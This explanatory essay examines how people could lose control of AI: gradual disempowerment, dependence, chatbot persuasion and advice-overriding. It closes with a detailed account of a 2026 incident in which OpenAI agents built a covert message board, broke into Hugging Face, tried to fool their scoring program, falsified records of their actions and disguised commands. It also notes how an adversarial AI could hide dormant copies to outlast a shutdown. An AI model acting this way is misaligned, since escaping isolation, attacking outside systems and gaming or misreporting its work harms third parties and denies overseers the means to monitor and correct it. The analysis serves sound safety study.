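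The prime minister could lose control even if the algorithm left the choice to her and she seemed to others to be in charge. Suppose there are ten possible policies, and an AI shows her three. She picks the one she likes best. By choosing which three to show, the AI can get her to pick any policy except the two she likes least.

Human advisers can also limit the options a leader sees. Henry Kissinger joked that officials would offer a president nuclear war, surrender and the present policy. A president can ask another department for more options. A prime minister advised by AI can also look elsewhere, as long as she has a second source that does not depend on the first, and another copy of the same model would not be enough.

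She can also test advice without understanding it. Patients accept operations they could not explain, partly because surgeons have track records. A weather-forecasting AI adds to its track record every day, but an AI that warns of financial crises has few chances to build one because crises are rare. If she follows its advice and no crisis comes, she can't easily tell whether the advice worked or the warning was false. Harari's example is therefore most convincing for rare, high-stakes decisions.

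### Sudden and gradual loss

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. The 2025 report required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The new definition can include cases where people know how to regain control but could do so only at extreme cost.

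The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats more cases as loss of control than the 2026 report does. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the code covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description because OpenAI had failed to direct its agents reliably, but it was not a loss of control in the 2026 report's sense because it ended when the company stopped the agents.

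The 2026 report concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them. This can happen only if the systems are able to do so, tend to use that ability, and operate in a setting that gives them the opportunity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* found that the studies it reviewed made loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, which it treats as a reason to keep monitoring. In passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer direct events, even though no system resists them.

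Writers usually imagine active loss as sudden and passive loss as gradual. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) includes both but recommends different responses. If the loss is accidental, for instance because agents interact too fast for people to supervise, circuit breakers like the one that halted trading in May 2010 may be enough. An adversarial system could adapt to them, hide dormant copies of itself and restart them when the emergency measures end. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes escalating measures, from isolating individual machines to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies, though such a shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe.

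A sudden loss of control is more likely than a gradual one to alert people that something has gone wrong. In a gradual loss, each step may be sensible and easy to reverse, even though reversing all of them would be very hard. For example, a bank saves money each time it does not replace a retiring loan officer, and it could hire another one later. Gradual dependence also makes a sudden emergency harder to end, because switching off AI systems does more damage once people depend on them.

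### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if no AI system deceives them or seeks power. It begins by claiming that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the institutions depend on people's labour, taxes and consent. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more, but that people overlook it because every society has had it.

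AI could end the economy's dependence on people. Kulveit and colleagues put payments for labour at about 60 per cent of US gross domestic product, and consumer spending at about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less in wages, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

People might still be well off. Suppose they account for 90 per cent of all spending and AI-run companies for 10 per cent. If people's spending then triples while the companies' grows a hundredfold, people are three times as rich, but their share of spending has fallen to 21 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy.

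States also depend on people. In August 1991 the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, an order that automated forces might have obeyed. Kulveit and colleagues also mention states that live on oil revenue and can ignore citizens who pay little tax. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and still is, so strong institutions can outlast at least part of the dependence on citizens that helped create them. Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument, since they do little paid work but rich democracies generally treat them well, partly because they vote. They also have working relatives who expect to grow old, an advantage that people in general would lose if hardly anyone worked.

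The argument about culture is that ideas have always needed human hosts, so an ideology that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed. If AI systems could create, select and pass on ideas, a harmful ideology could spread without this limit. Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney. These conversations became part of later models' training data, and models from other companies readily adopted the personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and companies now usually modify their products to prevent it, so people still controlled the outcome.

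Finally, these losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them earn more. Remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI and gives everyone an income, people depend on the government for money while it no longer depends on their work. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to influence outcomes even if each AI system did what its owner asked. They suggest limiting AI's role in important decisions, taxing the revenue it generates and creating AI delegates to represent people's interests, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

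People could lose influence before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that human workers will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams were more efficient but their work reflected human values less well, the economy could drift away from what people want while many people still had jobs.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that the feedback loops in their account only make matters worse, whereas historically people have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and changed their course. Beliefs about a technology can affect society before the technology itself does, much as a rumour can bring down a sound bank.

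One of Kulveit and colleagues' own examples, the tobacco industry, supports him. The industry spent decades shaping laws and attitudes in its favour, but doctors, courts and campaigners fought back, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to under 12 per cent in 2022.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that people may notice the danger and still fail to coordinate, because any company or country that holds back falls behind its rivals. The campaign against tobacco also succeeded in a society where people could vote, sue and refuse to buy cigarettes, and where neither governments nor doctors needed tobacco to do their jobs. Resistance to AI is therefore more likely to work before institutions depend on AI. Jedlička does not expect resistance to make the transition peaceful, and warns of a "social singularity", in which serious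 social conflict could break out in anticipation of advanced AI. If he is right, a smooth loss of control is less likely, but people could still lose control amid conflict.

### Instrumental succession

In *Instrumental succession*, Preston Estep studies a gradual loss of control inside the companies that build AI. Instrumental convergence depends on an AI having a fixed goal, and Estep argues that today's leading models lack one because they serve whatever goals their users bring. But the models' developers pursue survival, resources and improvement for them by guarding the weights, buying chips and electricity, and training better versions. He argues that as companies delegate more of this work to AI, the AI will gradually take over these dispositions and the power to act on them.

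Estep compares losing control to a car with controls for both a human driver and an AI. At first the human does all the driving while the AI learns. The AI gradually takes over, until the human's steering wheel and pedals no longer do anything. He cites the growing share of Anthropic's code that its own models write as evidence that people are moving from doing the work to reviewing it.

People can delegate work to an AI system without giving up control of its purpose. For example, a system that buys electricity for its developer may be pursuing a goal that the developer can quickly change. Control passes to the AI only when people can no longer change such goals, or when they also hand over decisions about which models to train and what behaviour to reward, and so stop directing AI's evolution as breeders would.

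Estep suggests that merging all the major AI systems into one might be the safest way to end dangerous competition between them. The merger would also remove the independent second source the prime minister needs to check her advice, so the whole world would depend on one system having the right aims.

### Whether anyone could pull the plug

Harari expects AI to take power by working inside bureaucracies rather than through a robot rebellion. In the Noema interview, he says that a top corporate lawyer is weaker than any lion in the savannah but more powerful than all the world's lions inside the American legal system. An AI system likewise gains power from the institutions that people connect it to. Neely (2026), in *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)*, summarises a later talk in which Harari said that a banker who can't use an axe can still clear a forest by moving documents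 through the financial system. Neely, who advises companies on AI, replies that a bureaucracy can also build in safeguards, such as appeals, audit trails and a named person authorised to override a decision.

Harari concludes that once billions of AI bureaucrats work in the world's hospitals, schools and armies, nobody will be able to switch them off, just as nobody could have stopped the Industrial Revolution. He accepts that people could stop a single faulty system.

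Many cases fall between these extremes. Nobody ended the Industrial Revolution, but governments phased out leaded petrol for road vehicles, and the last country to sell it stopped in 2021. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide in March 2019, and US airlines did not carry passengers on it again until December 2020. The grounding was extremely costly for Boeing but bearable for most travellers, because airlines had other planes. Stopping one AI model or one use of AI is similarly feasible if something else can do its work.

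Harari's argument is strongest if nearly all systems share the same fault and nothing can replace them. If the bank receives 5,000 applications a day and an officer can handle 20, it needs 250 officers to replace its lending system. With 25 officers, it could handle the most urgent tenth of applications. With none, it would have to stop lending until it had trained some, and it could not hire them from other banks if they had none either.

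The harm from switching AI off therefore depends largely on how well people prepare. Gruetzemacher recommends measures such as reserves of food and medicine, backup power and physical shutdown controls that AI cannot operate. These would make an emergency shutdown less harmful, so leaders would be more willing to order one in time.

### Chickens, infants and a chancellor

In the conversation The Nerve published, Harari said there is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, adding that "chickens don't control humans".

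The parasitic barnacle *Sacculina* has only a very narrow form of control over the crab it infects. It grows through the crab's body, sterilises it and makes it care for the barnacle's eggs as if they were its own. This ability took a very long time to evolve, and the barnacle can't give the crab a different task.

A weaker party can do well under a stronger one that cares about it without being in control. Infants get far more intelligent adults to feed them in the middle of the night because evolution gave most parents a strong desire to care for their children, but an infant cannot correct a parent who makes bad choices. Some researchers hope that alignment will lead more powerful AI to care about humans in a similar way.

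Rulers with cleverer advisers are better counterexamples. In 1890 the 31-year-old Kaiser Wilhelm II was able to force out Otto von Bismarck, a far more skilful politician, because the constitution let him dismiss the chancellor and other officials respected it. Harari himself gives another counterexample in the Noema interview, where he says experts in nuclear physics usually take orders from experts in ideology. He also notes that powerful subordinates overthrew, murdered or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors. Less intelligent people can therefore control more intelligent ones, though not reliably.

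These examples are weak evidence that people could control an AI system far more intelligent than any human, because they involve fairly small differences in intelligence and an adviser can't copy himself or work a thousand times faster than the ruler. The chicken example is also weak evidence that people would lose control, because chickens did not design humans, train them or write laws for them. Harari's rule is false as a claim about history. Still, a very large gap in intelligence would make it harder for people to detect manipulation, compare advisers and enforce rules, which are the main ways less intelligent rulers have kept control.

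### Whether people have control now

Control comes in degrees, so people can lose some of it without ever having had full control. Chin and colleagues mention the objection that people cannot lose control because they never had it. Nobody controls the world wheat market, and ministers often struggle to control their own ministries. These examples show that human control is incomplete, but a government can still tax bread, ration it or break up a bakery monopoly, and voters can replace the government. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are fairly well aligned with people's interests, so even the loss of partial influence would matter.

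Control could pass to a few people instead of to AI. Tech Times UK's *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control* (2026) reports the historian Jill Lepore's warning about an "artificial state" in which technology leaders put corporate control ahead of democratic government. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a trade-off between the two dangers. A powerful AI system that does not share its developers' goals might try to take over, while one that faithfully follows instructions could help whoever controls it do great harm. The paper argues that, with some luck, people could avoid both.

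The 2026 safety report's definition does not cover rule by a few people with obedient AI, because those few are still in control, although everyone else would have lost it. The rulers might also lose control before long. Harari warns dictators against rushing to adopt AI, because where one person has all the power, an AI system needs to manipulate only that person. A dictator who relied on AI for reports, policing and policy options would be in the same position as the prime minister, but with no free press or opposition to suggest alternatives.

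### Which losses need evolution

Most of these losses do not require natural selection, in which some variants leave more copies than others. A single program can spread out of control, as the Morris worm did in 1988. The bank can lose its last loan officers, the prime minister can come to depend on one adviser, and an AI company can hand over decisions about training to AI. A small group could seize power using identical copies of one obedient model.

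Gradual disempowerment requires strong incentives to adopt AI, usually from competition, but competition doesn't always involve natural selection. Every bank might replace its loan officers with AI because its directors see that this saves money, even if no bank fails. Selection among companies occurs if those that keep people in charge go out of business while the others expand and pass on their methods. Kulveit and colleagues rely on evolution most directly in their argument about culture, which treats ideas as variants that compete and spread.

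Evolution could make lost control harder to regain. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and no realistic way to restore it remains. If someone finds a way to stop a program that cannot change, that method will keep working, but a varied population of self-copying systems could become resistant to it, as bacteria do to antibiotics. Selection for chatbots that people find hard to give up could also make people less willing to use the controls they have, even if every off switch still works.

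## How far information and decisions already depend on AI

The bank that cannot stop its lending system is an invented example, but researchers have begun to measure how much people depend on AI. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of US adults say they use chatbots, and 24 per cent use them daily. People can use AI heavily and still have full control, as they do with calculators. How often they use it matters less than how much of what they read is written or selected by AI, how much it changes their minds, and whether they reject its advice when it is wrong.

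### AI text on the web

In a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater and colleagues ran a detector called Open Pangram on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It flagged 10 per cent of the pages collected in July 2026 as written or substantially edited by AI. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it flagged more than a third. But that figure is based only on pages that carry a date, which are 10 to 15 per cent of the total, and Pew warns that these are not a random sample.

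Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) got a much higher figure in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, using the same archive and detector plus a second detector for English pages. They estimated that 24 per cent of pages across all languages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, then by 8.1 points a year.

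One reason for the gap is that Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' mistakes. In the simplest form of this correction,

true share = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

where d is the share of AI pages that the detector catches and f is the share of human pages that it flags by mistake. Open Pangram flagged about 1 per cent of .com pages even before ChatGPT existed, so f is roughly 0.01. If it caught only half of all AI pages, a flagged share of 10 per cent would mean a true share of 18 per cent. The two groups also sampled pages differently. Language doesn't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

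Neither group counted readers, but Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how well other important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages on the best-connected sites, such as the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 per cent of pages on the least connected, such as those of dog walkers and hair salons. If people mostly read well-connected sites, AI has written a smaller share of what they read than of the web as a whole.

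People also read AI text that never appears on a web page. In February 2026, 60 per cent of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*. These summaries also select which facts a reader sees without opening a page. Nobody has measured how much of people's total reading AI now writes or selects.

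### Words that people pick up from models

People have started to talk a little more like chatbots. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that words ChatGPT favours became more common in spontaneous speech after its release. The researchers repeated the analysis with other dates in place of the release date and found that the shift was specific to the release. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer. Some of the favoured words later declined, perhaps because people had begun to associate them with AI.

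*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted spoken English but did not establish that AI caused it. Models may have amplified words that were already spreading, and ruling this out would require following individual speakers for years and recording how much AI text they read. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that such words became more common in news writing while comparable words did not. Some of that news may be written by AI, so speech is better evidence that people's own word use has changed.

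Dawkins's example of "For the sake of auld lang syne" is similar, since singers pick up the version they hear most clearly. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) argues that language models change which wordings people meet, but that people still select among them. The decline of some chatbot words fits this view, because people could still drop the variants that AI supplied.

### Models that choose between texts

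In other settings AI also does the selecting. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, asked language models to choose between items such as products and research papers, using descriptions written by people or by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models mostly favoured the items with AI-written descriptions, and did so more often than human judges. Without the human comparison, the models' preference could be explained by the AI descriptions being better.

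Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found a similar bias with résumés. Models preferred résumés they had written to those written by people, even when the quality was the same, with a bias of 67 to 82 per cent across major models. They also preferred their own résumés to those written by other models. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which reanalysed Laurito and colleagues' data, found that models preferred AI text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

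Whether models prefer their own text or AI text in general matters for Hendrycks's prediction that AI systems will favour their close relatives. A preference for its own text could help a model's lineage at the expense of others, while a shared preference for AI text helps all AI lineages at the expense of human writers. The evidence for a shared preference is stronger, since both sets of data show models favouring AI text over human text. This preference doesn't require kinship or loyalty, since it may come from training on similar data, but a person whose résumé a model rejects is harmed whatever the cause.

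### Experiments on social media feeds

Recommendation algorithms like those in Harari's Myanmar example have selected what people read for much longer than chatbots have. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that paid US users of X in the summer of 2023 to use either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The algorithm did not measurably change which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

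Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues explain that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was turned off. This could also explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect when researchers replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) raises the same problem, and adds that users in such experiments affect one another, which can hide an effect. The main result on X is less secure than it might seem from the sample of 4,965, because only about 1,200 participants had used the chronological feed before, and choosing that feed was unusual.

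*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different social media algorithms could benefit society. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension showed 9,386 participants on Facebook, Reddit and X either their normal feed or one of five alternatives, such as one that favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of growth.

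People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so a platform could change what its algorithm promotes without losing much business. The extension did not work on phones, and only 3,739 people answered the last survey. Both experiments measured averages among American adults, so they could easily miss an effect on the few people most inclined to violence, which was the danger in Myanmar.

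### Persuasion by chatbots

Chatbots can change people's political opinions when people agree to discuss politics with them. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models for about nine minutes on average. Opinions moved by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers told the models to rely on facts and evidence, and by 8.3 points when they told the models only to be as persuasive as possible. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

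The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Extra training made an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so rules that cover only a few large companies would not stop others from building persuasive chatbots. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point to the models' persuasive effect.

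Chatbots may be no more persuasive than ordinary campaigners. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with 30- to 60-second campaign videos in an experiment with 5,267 people and found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. The researchers in all these experiments also paid people for their attention, which chatbots can't do in ordinary use.

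For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it in everyday life. For eight weeks in August and September 2026, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted into a conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument with a chatbot at the end of the study moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

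The hidden persuasion was weak partly because it was rare. Although the researchers encouraged everyone to talk about economics, the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40 per cent of the group. If the effect came entirely from the other 60 per cent, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations among them, still only a sixth of the effect of an open argument. A chatbot that forced the subject into conversations would be easier to catch. People quickly noticed in May 2025 when xAI's chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball.

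This is good evidence against the fear that a company could secretly change its users' minds on a subject they never raise, but weaker evidence about subjects they do raise. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that quietly favoured it. Participants' opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote gives it a chance to influence them, and people may ask about thousands of subjects over a lifetime. No experiment has lasted long enough to measure the cumulative effect.

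### Advice that people can refuse

How often people override AI advice is a poor measure of their control unless we also know whether they override wrong advice more often than right advice. Suppose an AI system gives yes-or-no advice in 100 cases and is right in 90 of them. If people override 10 cases at random, they will on average correct one mistake and reverse nine good decisions. Although they were free to refuse the advice, only 82 decisions will be right, compared with 90 if they had always followed it.

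US mortgage lenders do overrule automated underwriting systems. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) studied applications that these systems had already assessed, and its 2021 draft noted that lenders often set tougher standards than the systems did. However, *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that most overrides by lenders are either no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage.

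Judges also overrule software. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites several recent studies in which people frequently overrode AI recommendations. In one small study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. But *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes how judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a low-risk score if the defendant was Black. The research is weak. One meta-analysis rated more than half of its 22 observational studies at serious risk of bias.

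In other cases people follow advice they should reject. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose job candidates with help from a racially biased AI and picked the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. Without AI they chose equally across groups. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when they were shown a correct rating presented as an AI's suggestion, and 46 per cent when the suggested rating was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 and 20 per cent correctly.

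*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reviews evidence that people may distrust an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still does better than they would, but may also give its advice more weight than the same advice from a person. People therefore don't defer to AI at one general rate, and a result from mortgage lending is weak evidence of what radiologists will do.

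### Refusal in name only

The lenders, judges and radiologists in these studies could all reject an algorithm's advice. Elsewhere, people have the formal right to refuse but little chance to use it. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 per cent of the length an algorithm had predicted, and that staff who missed the target risked being disciplined or losing their jobs. The company said the tool did not decide coverage.

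A lack of time can also weaken human control over decisions. In 2024 the magazine +972 quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system selected in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Nobody outside the army has measured how often analysts rejected a target, so the disagreement Harari described remains unresolved.

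When software screens out job applicants before anyone reads their résumés, no one has even a formal chance to overrule it in individual cases. The employer can still change or drop the software, but it never finds out how good the rejected candidates were, as with the rejected borrowers at the hypothetical bank.

### How much of AI development AI does

AI companies increasingly use AI to build AI. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed. A year later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI was writing about 90 per cent of the code in many of the company's teams. The companies report these figures themselves and have no common way of counting. One may count every line that an engineer accepts from an autocomplete tool, while another may count only code written by AI agents.

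The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of who is in charge. No company publishes the figures that matter for control, which are how many AI-written changes people examine properly and how often AI decides which models to train and what behaviour to reward.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of many AI agents acting together against their developer's wishes. OpenAI had given the agents difficult hacking exercises and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some exercises were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that nearly all the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

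METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how one stuck agent found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files in five days. They divided up work and handed out assignments. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face to try to learn how the program that scored their exercises worked.

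Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators, says the AI agents found a way to cheat within four hours. They then looked for ways to fool the scoring program, because they wrongly believed it would also check how they had got their answers. The attack did not improve their scores. They tried to falsify records of their own actions for the same reason, and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

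Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to join. One hesitated but went ahead after another agent posted its approval. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part.

Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut the intruders out the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI still did not know its agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when a security alert led the company to start stopping the runs. In late May, employees had seen agents using an earlier message board, but the warning did not reach the people in charge of the response. OpenAI estimates that its system for monitoring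 models' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had turned it on for these tests.

The agents easily meet the definition by Kenton and colleagues, because they changed their plans when a route failed or when their beliefs about the scoring changed. They also coordinated, though often badly. But they did not evolve by natural selection. OpenAI's software started them, and nothing in METR's account suggests that successful agents gave rise to more agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which natural selection would favour among identical copies, according to Hamilton's rule. But no population of agents had gone through generations in which such help led to more copies, and METR attributes the behaviour to a general inclination to help their peers.

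Techniques spread from agent to agent, including a way of disguising commands that turned up in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined. Over a longer period, ideas copied on such a message board might evolve as memes do, but METR did not test whether altered versions replaced the originals. Training better explains the agents' habits. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced attempts to probe forbidden systems. When engineers unknowingly wiped the first message board in early July, new agents soon built another, because the model's weights still disposed it to look for such a channel.

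OpenAI set the dates that METR's account covered and could remove confidential information from it. METR and OpenAI also agreed to leave out some questions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

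### Where control has weakened

People's ability to see what AI systems are doing has weakened more than any other part of human control. OpenAI took 11 days to notice a large operation on its own computers, and the investigators then needed AI to understand it. The evidence on the other parts of control is more mixed.

| Part of control | Evidence of weakening | Evidence that it holds | What nobody has measured |
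|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | OpenAI learned of the attack after its victim did | Monitoring would have caught it early | How much of what people read AI selects |
| Set aims | Training reinforced probing that OpenAI did not want | Stray and colleagues changed what feeds promote at little cost in use | How many decisions about training AI makes |
| Refuse advice | Radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions | Lenders and judges often overrule software | How often soldiers reject AI-selected targets |
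| Correct | Turning off X's algorithm did not reverse its effects | OpenAI's usual safeguards cut attempts to compromise systems over a hundredfold in later tests | Effects of chatbots on opinion over many years |
| Stop | OpenAI's response came late | OpenAI stopped the runs and paused some training | What it would cost banks or hospitals to work without AI |

The missing figure on how easily people could stop using AI is probably the most important, because they can recover from many other failures if they can switch a system off without serious harm. OpenAI could stop its tests because nobody outside the company depended on them. A hospital could measure its dependence on AI by working without it for a day and recording which tasks its staff could no longer do. Many hospitals already run similar drills for computer failures.
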